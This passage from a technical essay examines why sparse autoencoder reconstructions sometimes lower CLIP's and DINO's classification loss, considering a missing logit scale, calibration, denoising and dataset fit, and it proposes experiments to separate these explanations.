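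*Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* reports another partial success, with sparsemax SAEs. The researchers tested CLIP on eleven datasets, using reconstructions that kept only the top 1, 5, 10 or 50 latents. With 10 or 50 latents, SAE-based models beat the original on two datasets, EuroSAT (satellite images) and DTD (textures). These images differ greatly from the natural images used in pre-training, so the researchers take the result as a sign that the learned latents generalise. But they selected the latents for each class and used them as a mask on the reconstruction, and the gain may come from this selection. Putting the SAE's ordinary reconstruction into CLIP on the same two datasets would show how much of the gain remains.

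## What the reported loss measures

CLIP's original loss in the Prisma tables is 6.762, which is surprisingly high for a working classifier. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would give a loss of 6.908 (ln 1000), only 0.146 higher, yet CLIP ViT-B/32 classifies most ImageNet photographs correctly. The most likely explanation is that the evaluation left out a number that CLIP normally multiplies its similarities by, which would change what a fall in the loss means.

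### The missing scale

Let $s_i$ be an image's cosine similarity with the sentence for class $i$, out of $N$ classes, and let $c$ be the correct class. The cross-entropy for the image is

$$\text{loss} = -\ln \frac{e^{\tau s_c}}{e^{\tau s_1} + e^{\tau s_2} + \dots + e^{\tau s_N}}.$$

The scale $\tau$ controls how much differences in similarity affect the probabilities. CLIP learns it during training, reaching about 100. The scale has to be large because the similarities lie close together. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.30 with the correct sentence and 0.15 with each of the other 999. With a scale of 100, the correct class gets a probability of 99.97% and the loss is 0.0003. With a scale of 1, which leaves the cosines unchanged, the probability is 0.116% and the loss is 6.758, very close to the figure in the Prisma tables.

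No model can have a low loss if the loss is computed from raw cosines. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so even a perfect classifier, with a similarity of 1 for the correct class and −1 for all the others, would have a loss of 4.91. The worst possible loss would be 8.91.

This explanation is an inference from the numbers, and reading the evaluation code in the Prisma toolkit would check it directly. The scale need not be exactly 1, since a scale of 2 would also fit if the similarities were half as far apart. But a scale near 100 would be very hard to reconcile with a loss of 6.762 for a model that classifies well.

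### The loss as an average margin

With raw cosines, the loss has a simple approximation. Let $\bar{s}$ be the mean of the $N$ similarities and $v$ their variance. When the similarities are close together, the average of $e^{s_i}$ is about $e^{\bar{s}}(1 + v/2)$, so the logarithm of the sum is about $\ln N + \bar{s} + v/2$. Subtracting $s_c$ gives

$$\text{loss} \approx \ln N - (s_c - \bar{s}) + \frac{v}{2}.$$

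The margin $s_c - \bar{s}$ is how much more similar the image is to the correct sentence than to the average sentence. The variance term is usually small. It would be 0.00125 if the similarities had a standard deviation of 0.05. CLIP's average margin is therefore about 0.146 or slightly more.

The zero-ablation loss is a second reason to think that the scale is missing. Setting the whole residual stream to zero gives every image the same output and the same list of similarities. Averaged over equally common classes, the margin is then zero, and the formula gives a loss of $\ln N + v/2$. If the similarities have a standard deviation of 0.03, raw cosines give a loss of 6.908. A scale of 100 raises the standard deviation to 3, which makes the variance term about 4.5 and the loss about 11.4. In the steering paper, Joseph and colleagues report a zero-ablation loss of 6.908 at all eleven layers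 where they tested TopK SAEs. A scale of 100 would give this loss only if the fixed output were almost equally similar to all 1,000 sentences, whichever layer they zeroed.

With zero ablation at the level of guessing, both differences in the formula for loss recovered are distances below $\ln N$. Apart from the variance term, loss recovered is therefore the average margin with the SAE divided by the average margin without it. The TopK SAE on the CLS token at layer 11 scores 102.97%, so the average margin is about 3% wider with the SAE than without it. The CLS-only ReLU SAE at the same layer scores 84.19%, so the average margin is about 16% narrower.

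A smaller variance in the similarities is an unlikely alternative explanation for the 0.0044 fall in loss at layer 11. To produce the whole fall, their standard deviation would have to drop from at least 0.094 to zero, which would also eliminate the margin.

### A wider margin and the same answers

The average margin is a poor measure of accuracy, which depends on whether the correct class's sentence scores higher than that of the highest-scoring wrong class. The raw-cosine loss gives that wrong class hardly more weight than any other.

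In an invented example, CLIP is given a photograph of a dog whose breed it could easily confuse with another. The SAE's reconstruction raises the similarity with the correct breed slightly and the similarity with the wrong breed by a little more.

| | Original activation | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity with the correct breed | 0.300 | 0.305 |
| Similarity with the wrong breed | 0.290 | 0.310 |
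| Similarity with each of the other 998 classes | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| CLIP's answer | correct | wrong |
| Loss with raw cosines | 6.7581 | 6.7531 |
| Loss with a scale of 100 | 0.31 | 0.97 |

The raw-cosine loss falls by 0.005, slightly more than the average fall at layer 11, even though CLIP now misclassifies the photograph. With the usual scale, the loss triples. A reconstruction that blurred the differences between breeds but made dogs as a group stand out more could therefore lower both accuracy and the loss in the Prisma tables.

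The margin can also widen without any change in CLIP's answers. A cosine depends only on direction, so it in effect rescales every embedding to length one. Suppose part of an image's embedding is equally similar to every class sentence. This part contributes nothing to the choice between classes, but it takes up some of the length. Let it lie at right angles to the rest and hold 6% of the squared length. If the reconstruction drops it, the remaining embedding has a length of √0.94, and rescaling it to length one stretches every difference between classes. A margin of 0.15 becomes

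$$\frac{0.15}{\sqrt{0.94}} = 0.155.$$

The margin is 3.1% wider, which would lower the loss by 0.0047, almost as much as it fell at layer 11. The ranking of the classes and the accuracy do not change.

In this example, the cosine between the old and new embeddings is √0.94, or 0.970. The Prisma table has a cosine of 0.949 for the layer-11 SAE. If this compares CLIP's final embeddings with and without the SAE, dropping a class-neutral part of this kind could widen the margin by a factor of at most 1 / 0.949, or about 5%. The observed 3% is within that limit. (The 0.949 might instead compare the activation with its reconstruction, before CLIP computes the embedding.)

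Shrinking a part of the embedding that favors no class, while otherwise keeping it, could change the margin more for the same cosine between the original and reconstructed embeddings. If that part held half of the embedding's squared length and the SAE's reconstruction made it 6% shorter, the margin would widen by about 3% while the cosine stayed above 0.999.

It is unknown whether the SAE does either of these things, but there is a simple test. One could record each image's mean similarity, margin over the mean and gap to the closest rival, with and without the SAE. If all the differences between an image's similarities grow by the same factor, rescaling explains the fall in loss. If the gap to the closest rival grows by a larger factor than the margin over the mean, the reconstruction has also made close decisions easier.

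### A loss that rises in every row

The steering paper also reports a CLIP loss on a very different scale. For the ReLU SAEs on the outputs of CLIP's MLP blocks, Joseph and colleagues give an original loss of about 3.41, which corresponds to a typical probability of 3.3%. Zeroing the output of one block raises the loss to as much as 16.3. Raw cosines can't give a loss above 8.91 with 1,000 classes, so this evaluation must have used a larger scale or a different kind of output.

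All 24 SAEs in this set raised the loss. The table shows the rise for the strongest and weakest penalties at each layer.

| Layer | Rise with L1 coefficient 10⁻⁴ | Rise with L1 coefficient 10⁻⁵ | Loss with the block's output zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.089 | 0.016 | 4.34 |
| 1 | 1.107 | 0.062 | 16.3 |
| 2 | 0.130 | 0.008 | 6.18 |
| 3 | 0.082 | 0.008 | 4.58 |
| 4 | 0.072 | 0.004 | 4.79 |
| 5 | 0.061 | 0.003 | 5.14 |

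At every layer, the SAE with the weaker penalty and more accurate reconstruction does less damage, as expected if reconstruction errors are simply harmful. The largest rise in loss, at layer 1, corresponds to a drop in the typical probability from 3.3% to 1.1%.

The smallest rises in loss are less certain. The original loss varies from 3.407 to 3.417 across rows, so a rise of 0.003 is smaller than the variation between evaluations. But each comparison uses two losses from the same row, and all 24 show a rise.

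These results stop at layer 5, so they don't contradict the falls in loss in the Prisma tables, which begin at layer 7 for CLIP. Repeating the 3.41 evaluation at layers 7 to 11 would show whether those reconstructions still lower the loss when the closest rivals count for more.

The raw-cosine loss may also help explain why the steering paper's TopK SAEs left the loss unchanged despite their rough reconstructions. Errors that blur similar classes hardly affect this loss, as the dog example shows. But the loss would stay the same to three decimal places only if the average margin stayed within about 0.7% of its original value at all eleven layers. Another column in the same table makes a fault in the evaluation more likely. It appears to compare CLIP's output with and without the SAE, and its cosine is 1.0 in every row, while the corresponding column for the MLP SAEs runs from 0.897 to 0.999.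 Rounding to one decimal place could hide a cosine as low as 0.95, so the column doesn't prove that the reconstructions never reached the rest of the model.

### Confidence and accuracy

The missing scale doesn't explain the falls in DINO's loss. DINO has no text encoder, so its loss can't come from cosines between images and sentences. Its original loss of about 1.885 corresponds to a typical probability of 15%, much better than guessing, and zero ablation raises the loss to about 7. The missing scale doesn't explain Fry's result either, because CLIP's contrastive loss includes the scale.

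Even on a normal scale, cross-entropy depends on a model's confidence as well as its accuracy. A model is well calibrated if the two match, so that answers it gives a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time. Softening an overconfident model's probabilities can lower its loss, and so can sharpening an underconfident model's.

Suppose a model chooses between two classes. It always gives its choice a probability of 90%, but it is right only 80% of the time. Its loss is

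$$-0.8 \ln 0.9 - 0.2 \ln 0.1 = 0.545.$$

If the model gave its choice 80% instead, the loss would fall by 8%, to 0.500, with every answer unchanged. Lowering its confidence from 90% to just 89.6% would reduce the loss by 0.8%, the size of DINO's largest fall. A change in confidence could also produce Fry's fall of 6%.

An SAE could easily change a model's confidence. If a reconstruction captures only part of the variation between images, it lies closer to the average activation than the original does. The model's scores may then differ less between classes, which makes its probabilities more even. In CLIP, rescaling the embedding can have the opposite effect, as in the example with the class-neutral part.

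With raw cosines, CLIP is extremely underconfident. It gives every class a probability close to 0.1%, even though its top choice is usually right. Stretching the differences between its similarities therefore lowers the loss, which reaches its minimum at a far larger scale. The same stretch would matter much less with the scale restored to 100. Making every difference 3% larger is equivalent to raising the scale from 100 to 103, which would barely change the loss if 100 is already close to the best value for ImageNet.

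Temperature fitting can separate a change in confidence from a change in the answers. It divides all of a model's scores by a number $T$, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. A higher temperature makes the probabilities softer and a lower one makes them sharper, but the ranking of the classes stays the same. A test of an SAE would go as follows:

1. Split the test images into two halves.
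2. On the first half, find the temperature that gives the lowest loss for the original model. Then do the same, separately, for the model with the SAE's reconstruction in place.
3. On the second half, compare the two models' losses, each at its own best temperature, and compare their accuracies.

If the SAE's advantage disappears, the reconstruction had only made the model more or less confident overall. If an advantage remains, the reconstruction has changed how the classes compare within images, or has made the model's confidence track image difficulty more closely. Comparing accuracies helps distinguish these two effects, since a change in confidence alone doesn't change the model's answers. For CLIP, the procedure would also correct for the missing scale, because multiplying the raw cosines by 100 is the same as dividing them by a temperature of 0.01.

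Each model needs its own fitted temperature. If both used the original model's temperature, a reconstruction that only corrected the original's overconfidence on new images would still look better.

The accuracies in the steering paper can't replace this test, because Joseph and colleagues measured CLIP with selected latents switched off. In one case, they switched off 495 latents connected with written text at the last layer, to stop CLIP from being misled by words in pictures, and ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points. They also switched off random latents as a control. With the TopK SAEs that have 64 active latents, this left accuracy on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, at exactly 92.78% at all twelve layers, the same as for the unmodified model. Replacing whole activations with such rough reconstructions would probably have changed at least a few answers, so they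 may have kept the reconstruction error in place, as Stevens and colleagues did in their edits.

The test would take little new work for the clearest CLIP case. *CLIP Sparse Autoencoder Checkpoint* gives no loss or accuracy for CLIP with the SAE in place, but it identifies the exact model, a CLIP ViT-B/32 that LAION trained on the DataComp.XL image collection and released. Anyone with that model, the released SAE and the ImageNet test images could compute the loss with the usual scale and count how many of the model's answers change.

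## What could make an imperfect copy work better

An SAE's reconstruction can lower a model's loss by rescaling the embedding or changing the model's confidence, without correcting any answers. It could also lower the loss by leaving out a part of the activation that makes the model's predictions worse. In the Prisma paper, Joseph and colleagues suggest that the SAE removes noise. A commenter under Fry's post had earlier suggested that an SAE trained on ImageNet keeps only what matters for ImageNet, and Fry agreed.

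### When an error can help

Let $e = x - \hat{x}$ be the part of the activation that the reconstruction leaves out, and let $L$ be the loss as a function of the activation. For a small $e$,

$$L(\hat{x}) \approx L(x) - g \cdot e + \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{\top} H e.$$

Here $g$ is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and $H$ is a matrix that describes how the loss curves. If $e$ is random, $g \cdot e$ averages zero. That leaves the curvature term, which is usually positive in a trained model, so random errors tend to raise the loss. The loss falls on average only if $g \cdot e$ is larger on average than the curvature term, which means the part left out must tend to point in a direction that raises the loss. If $g \cdot e$ averaged 0.010 and the curvature term 0.006, the loss would fall by 0.004, about as much as in the clearest CLIP case.

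If part of the activation regularly raised the loss, gradient descent would tend to change the model's weights until it no longer did. So if an SAE's reconstruction lowers the loss, this suggests that the test differs from the model's training, or that the SAE does something the weights can't easily do. The ImageNet explanation relies on the first possibility. Denoising can rely on the second, because an SAE can choose a different small set of directions for every image.

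### Denoising

"Noise" here means variation in the activation that doesn't help with the task, not randomness, since CLIP and DINO give the same activations each time they process the same image. One possible source is superposition. If the directions for different concepts overlap slightly, every concept present in an image also produces a weak signal for several others. An SAE that rebuilds the activation from only the strong features would drop some of this interference.

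A rough calculation suggests that an SAE with few active latents could remove most of the noise in an activation. Suppose the noise is spread evenly over CLIP's 768 dimensions. A TopK SAE with 64 active latents rebuilds each activation from 64 directions and a fixed offset. If the noise didn't affect which latents were active, the reconstruction would keep 64/768 of the noise's squared length, or about 8%. The true share would be higher, because some latents are in the top 64 only because of the noise. For Fry's SAE, which has an average of 26 active latents in 1,024 dimensions, the same calculation gives 2.5%.

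This mechanism depends on having few active latents, but several of the SAEs that lowered the loss have many. The all-token SAEs on CLIP had between 1,293 and 1,688 active latents at the layers where the loss fell, and the best DINO SAE had 1,086. An SAE with more active latents than dimensions has enough directions to copy the noise too, so a shortage of latents can't explain the roughly 2% of the variance that these SAEs leave out.

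The L1 penalty could still remove some noise, because it lowers weak and strong latents by the same amount, which is a larger share of the weak ones. But most of the all-token SAEs on CLIP use a coefficient of 10⁻⁵, which lowers a latent that doesn't overlap with others by at most about 0.004. Unless CLIP's activations are very small, this would remove little noise.

Joseph and colleagues based their suggestion on how the gain changes with depth. With their TopK SAEs on the CLS token, the reduction in loss grows from 0.0001 at layer 7 to 0.0044 at layer 11, though they add that the precise mechanism is unclear. The amount left out doesn't explain this growth, since the unexplained share of the variance rises only from 10% to 16% over the same layers.

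The gain grew with depth, which fits better with noise that builds up as each layer adds to the residual stream than with later layers turning the noise into larger errors. If noise builds up, an SAE at the end can remove more of it. If later layers amplified it, removing it early should help most. Amplification also can't explain the gain at layer 11, because no layers follow it. In DINO, however, the largest gain came at layer 7, with four layers still to follow, so amplification remains possible there.

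### Fit to ImageNet

The commenter pointed out that the CLIP model Fry used learned from about 400 million captioned web images, which include many things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so some directions in its activations are useful for web images but not for ImageNet. An SAE trained on ImageNet photographs learns to rebuild the directions in which those photographs vary, and leaves much of the rest in its error. In this account, when the test also uses ImageNet, what the SAE leaves out is mostly a distraction. The commenter added that label sentences such as "A photo of a tabby cat" differ from ordinary web captions, which widens the gap between the test and CLIP's training.

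The same reasoning applies to the CLIP model in the Prisma paper, which was trained on DataComp.XL, another large web collection. It would also explain why the loss in Fry's test fell below the original model's so early in the SAE's training. Fry argued that ImageNet isn't very varied and that relatively few features may recover most of CLIP's activations on it. An SAE could learn the most common of these features from a few dozen images per class.

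As support, Fry pointed to the latents for dogs. ImageNet has 118 dog classes, and the images that most strongly activated these latents showed many different breeds, while latents for other subjects mixed classes much less. This shows that the SAE adapted to a dataset full of dogs, but it doesn't explain why the reconstructions would work better. Latents that mix breeds should make it harder to match a dog with its own label. The contrastive loss might hide that damage, because it compares an image only with the sentences in its batch. In a batch of 100, about 12 sentences would name a dog breed, and any model that recognises a dog could easily reject the other 88.

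Another of Fry's checks is evidence against the explanation. If the SAE keeps what matters for ImageNet labels, its latents should relate to those labels in CLIP's shared space of images and text. Fry tried to explain the latents by comparing them with the label sentences, but this didn't work at all. The commenter found the failure surprising for an SAE that was supposed to have captured the directions that lower the loss. The evidence is weak, though, because Fry spent less than a day on the attempt.

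### The problem of DINO

Broader training data can't explain why SAE reconstructions lowered DINO's loss at five of twelve layers, as it might for CLIP. DINO learned from ImageNet, the same images that Joseph and colleagues used to train its SAEs, so it had no wider collection to learn surplus directions from.

An imperfect copy of DINO's activations might work better than the original because DINO was trained on images that match the test's, but for a different task. DINO learns to match two crops of the same picture, and anything that identifies the picture can help, including its lighting and background. Classification needs only what the members of a class have in common. The SAE has no labels to identify these shared features, but it has a limited number of latents, and it reduces its average error most by using them for patterns that recur across many images. Its reconstructions are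 therefore more likely to lose details peculiar to a few pictures. If class features recur and distracting details don't, the reconstruction would favour the class features.

The Prisma paper doesn't say what kind of classifier turned DINO's activations into a loss. If the classifier was fitted to ImageNet's training images, it may have learned to rely on details that happened to fit those images. A reconstruction that drops such details could lower the loss on new photographs, much as regularisation does. Fitting a new classifier to the reconstructions and comparing it with one fitted to the original activations would show whether the gain comes from DINO or from the classifier.

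In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025), Olson, Hinck and colleagues used ImageNet images to train SAEs on the final outputs of DINOv2, CLIP and a ResNet, an older type of image model. The ResNet makes the comparison useful because it had learned only from ImageNet. They then fitted one linear classifier to each model's original outputs and another to the SAE's latents. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly with the original outputs and then with the latents.

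| Test images | DINOv2 | CLIP | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 83.2 → 83.8 | 79.7 → 81.9 | 80.1 → 78.3 |
| ImageNet-V2 (new photographs) | 75.0 → 75.5 | 70.2 → 72.5 | 68.6 → 66.4 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 62.2 → 63.4 | 53.5 → 53.8 | 28.8 → 25.4 |
| ImageNet-A (hard photographs) | 58.2 → 61.8 | 42.1 → 39.6 | 5.0 → 2.6 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons, sculptures) | 75.2 → 66.3 | 57.5 → 55.8 | 27.3 → 23.2 |

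For the two models with broader training, the latents did better on ordinary photographs and worse on artistic renditions, as expected from an SAE fitted to ImageNet photographs. They also did better on drawings, which fits that explanation less well. The ResNet lost accuracy on every test, which Olson and colleagues attribute to its being trained only on ImageNet.

SAEs trained without a sparsity penalty gave results similar to those with the original outputs, so the gains don't come simply from giving the classifier eight times as many inputs. The researchers caution that more careful tuning could have raised the scores of the original outputs. The experiment also tests reconstructions only indirectly, because a new classifier can reweight the latents in ways that CLIP itself can't.

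Unlike DINO, the ResNet learned to predict ImageNet's labels, so both its training images and its task matched the test, and the SAE didn't help. DINO's images matched but its task did not, and reconstructions sometimes helped. CLIP's training images and the form of its captions both differed from the test's. These results fit the idea that an SAE can help only when a model has learned things the test doesn't need, but the measures differ too much between the experiments for the pattern to be more than suggestive.

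### Accuracy on other datasets

If a reconstruction helps because it fits ImageNet, it should do better on ImageNet than on other datasets. The most direct data come from *Sparse CLIP* (2026), in which Qin, Venhoff and colleagues replaced CLIP ViT-B/32's activations at layer 11 with reconstructions from a Prisma SAE trained only on ImageNet. Accuracy on ImageNet fell 1.3 points, from 68.8% to 67.5%. On ten other datasets, including ObjectNet (everyday objects in unusual positions) and collections of flowers, cars and aircraft, the average drop was 1.4 points, ranging from 0.5 for pets to 3.8 for flowers.

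ImageNet thus had no clear advantage, although the SAE was trained only on ImageNet. This counts against the ImageNet explanation, but not decisively, because the SAE is probably not one of those that lowered the loss. Qin and colleagues list 2.8% of its latents as active, or about 1,400 of 49,152, so it can't be the TopK SAE, which has 64 active. Their figure is close to the average for the all-token ReLU SAE at layer 11, which raised CLIP's loss by 0.003. If it is that SAE, a tiny rise in the Prisma loss accompanied a drop in accuracy of more than a percentage point.

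Qin and colleagues also write that SAEs added after training often degrade performance. Their examples from language models concern probing (fitting classifiers to latents) and unlearning, not plain reconstruction, but their own CLIP results support this claim. So do the earlier accuracy tests, in which plain reconstructions usually lowered accuracy even though the SAEs had trained on images from the test dataset.

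The clearest gain in accuracy from an imperfect replacement comes from Chatzoudis and colleagues' cross-layer transcoders, which predict the outputs of MLP blocks. On 10,000 CIFAR-100 images, using these predictions in place of the blocks' outputs for the spatial tokens at layers 8 to 11 raised CLIP ViT-B/32's accuracy from 61.65% to 63.53%. Starting the replacement at layer 3 instead cut accuracy to 55.83%, because errors in the earlier layers spread to the later ones.

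The design that produced this gain keeps the 128 latents with the largest absolute values. It explained less of the variance than a design that keeps the 128 largest positive latents (88.9% against 91.0%), but its accuracy was higher. Predicting the MLP outputs more faithfully therefore doesn't explain the improvement.

Small gains in accuracy can easily be chance. In one replacement at layers 7 to 11, accuracy rose by only 0.05 points, but 15% of CLIP's answers changed. If all 1,500 of these had switched between right and wrong at random, the net change would have a standard deviation of √1,500, about 39 images, or 0.39 points. The gain of 1.88 points is far outside that range, even for the best of more than 200 combinations. The gains on COCO and the 100-class subset of ImageNet are at most about half a point, which is not clearly distinguishable from chance.

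CIFAR-100 is also the dataset that looks least like CLIP's training images. Its pictures are 32 pixels wide, and enlarging them sevenfold for CLIP makes them very blurry. The transcoders were trained on CIFAR-100 itself, so they may have learned to leave out what CLIP's later layers wrongly add when they process blurry pictures. That would be both a fit to the dataset and a form of denoising.

Access to earlier layers doesn't seem essential. When Chatzoudis and colleagues compared their method with ordinary transcoders, which use only the input to the same block, the two had similar accuracy in most settings.

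### Focus on the main subject

An imperfect copy might also work better because its short list of features favours the main subject of a picture. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, even if it shows several things. If so, dropping the weaker features would help on ImageNet but hurt on tasks that need the whole scene.

Qin and colleagues found this kind of pattern in CLIP models that they trained to be sparse from the start. They lengthened the image and text embeddings to 55,296 entries, used a ReLU to keep every entry at zero or above, and trained with CLIP's usual contrastive loss. About 365 entries were active on average. Compared with an ordinary CLIP of the same size, the sparse model classified cropped objects more accurately (55.5% against 53.3%) and did better on ImageNet-A (71.9% against 67.8%). It was worse at matching pictures with captions, ranking a correct caption first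 for 59.9% of pictures, against 62.7% for the ordinary model.

Qin and colleagues suggest that the sparse model concentrates on the dominant subject, while captions often describe several subjects. However, its accuracy on ImageNet itself fell slightly, from 78.0% to 77.1%. The model also had no reconstruction step, so the result is only a hint about what to look for in SAEs. If Fry's gain came from a focus on the main subject, the same SAE should make CLIP worse at matching pictures to detailed captions.

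### Language models

Researchers usually test language models on text similar to their training data, using the loss the models were trained to minimise. There is little reason to expect reconstructions to lower the loss in that case, and the language SAEs whose scores were quoted earlier all recovered less than 100% of the loss.

Wes Gurnee (2024), in *SAE Reconstruction Errors Are (Empirically) Pathological*, found that errors from SAEs harm GPT-2 more than random errors of the same size. In terms of the earlier formula, these SAEs left out something useful, and removing it raised the loss. The comparison may favor random errors, because activations tend to vary mainly in a limited set of directions, and much of a random error lies in other directions that the model may hardly use. An SAE's error is more likely to lie in the directions where activations vary. A fairer control would draw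 random errors with the same spread across directions as real activations.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison between the errors of the CLIP or DINO SAEs that lowered the loss and random errors of the same size. It would take one extra run per layer. If the random errors also lowered CLIP's loss, the cause would be how the test measures loss rather than what the SAE leaves out.

If the ImageNet explanation is right, reconstructions should make a model worse when the test data differ from the SAE's training data, and better when the two match. Reconstructions from the SAEs that Rajaram and colleagues trained on LLaVA-NeXT did lower accuracy on questions unlike the captions in the training data. But there was no sign of a gain on held-out captions from the same collection, where the loss recovered was only fairly close to that of SAEs on text-only language models.

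Other ways of removing information can also improve a language model. In *The Truth Is in There*, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) replaced weight matrices in selected layers with low-rank approximations, which keep only a matrix's strongest directions, and accuracy rose on some tasks. This makes it more plausible that some components of a trained network hurt its performance on a particular test. But the method changes weights instead of activations and does not use sparse features. It also depends on choosing the right layers, whereas an SAE is trained without regard to the test. If the analogy holds, a low-rank copy of CLIP's activations might lower the loss as much as an SAE's reconstruction does.

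### Removing chosen latents

In the steering paper, Joseph and colleagues improved CLIP by switching off particular latents, which shows that part of an activation can mislead a model. One of their tests asked CLIP to tell men from women in CelebA's portraits, where hair colour can mislead it. To find latents for blond hair, they selected every latent $j$ whose average value was higher on portraits of blond people by more than a threshold $\tau$:

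$$\text{average of } f_j \text{ (blond)} > \text{average of } f_j \text{ (not blond)} + \tau.$$

They chose $\tau$ by its effect on accuracy on a separate validation set and then set the selected latents to zero. At the best layers, 7 and 8, accuracy for the group on which CLIP was least accurate rose from 77.78% to 81.11%. The same procedure applied to CLIP's own neurons never raised it above 78.89%.

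The gain may be only six portraits. Every accuracy reported for the hardest group is a multiple of 1/180, so the group probably had 180 portraits, and the number correct would have risen from 140 to 146. Joseph and colleagues also report the best-performing SAE for each layer. The results are more convincing for pictures with misleading words written on them. Switching off latents connected with text raised accuracy from 54% to 79% on one of three test sets, and by smaller amounts on the other two.

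Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, used a similar approach on microscope images of prostate tissue. Such images vary with the scanner and with how the laboratory prepared the tissue, which can mislead a model that predicts whether the cancer will return. The researchers trained an SAE on matched images of the same tissue from two scanners. They used a simple classifier to find the latents that best distinguished the scanners, and set these to zero before training a second classifier to predict relapse.

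Removing some latents improved predictions on images prepared or scanned differently from the training images. The best number to remove depended on whether the test images came from the same source as the training images, so the same latent can hurt predictions in one test and help them in another.

Both methods use labels to decide what to remove. The labels mark hair colour or the presence of text in the steering paper, and the scanner in EXPOSE. A plain reconstruction uses no labels, so it keeps the blond-hair latent if hair colour accounts for much of the variation between portraits, even when hair colour misleads the model. The gains from targeted removal show that harmful parts exist, but they don't show that an SAE's error tends to contain them.

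### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The most direct experiment would vary the images used to train the SAE and the images used to test it. The table shows what each explanation predicts for CLIP.

| SAE trained on | Tested on | If the SAE removes noise | If the SAE fits ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet | loss falls | loss falls |
| ImageNet | images unlike ImageNet | loss falls, if the latents still apply | loss rises |
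| web images | web images | loss falls | loss doesn't fall |
| web images | ImageNet | loss falls | loss falls less, or not at all |

Daujotas's SAE, trained on LAION-2B, would suit the third row. Someone could put its reconstructions into the CLIP model it was made for and compute the contrastive loss on LAION images and captions that the SAE hadn't seen. Its explained variance is low, so a rise in loss might only mean that the reconstructions are poor, but a fall would be hard to explain by a fit to ImageNet.

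A second set of experiments would keep the images fixed and change the kind of error. The TopK SAE on the CLS token at layer 11 explains 84% of the variance, and other methods can produce copies that are equally inaccurate:

- Principal component analysis finds the directions in which CLIP's activations on ImageNet vary most. A copy that keeps just enough of them to explain 84% of the variance would use the same directions for every image. If it lowered the loss as much as the SAE does, sparsity would not be necessary.
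- Moving every activation 40% of the way towards the average also leaves 16% of the variance unexplained, because 0.4² = 0.16. This removes no particular direction. If it lowered the loss as much, neither denoising nor a fit to ImageNet would be needed.
- Adding random errors of the same length would repeat Gurnee's comparison in CLIP.

If sparsity itself matters, the SAE should beat all three. As the number of active latents $k$ increases from 64 towards 768, a TopK SAE can copy more noise, so the gain should shrink steadily. If the gain stayed the same while the copy became more accurate, it would have to come from leaving out the small part still in the error.

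A researcher could also test the error on its own by adding the error from one image to the reconstruction of another. If the errors are only noise, these mixtures should do about as well as the original activations. If the errors contain information that CLIP uses, the mixtures should do worse, because each would have lost its own image's information and gained another's. Running the test separately on ImageNet and on web images would show whether the same kind of error is useless on one and useful on the other.
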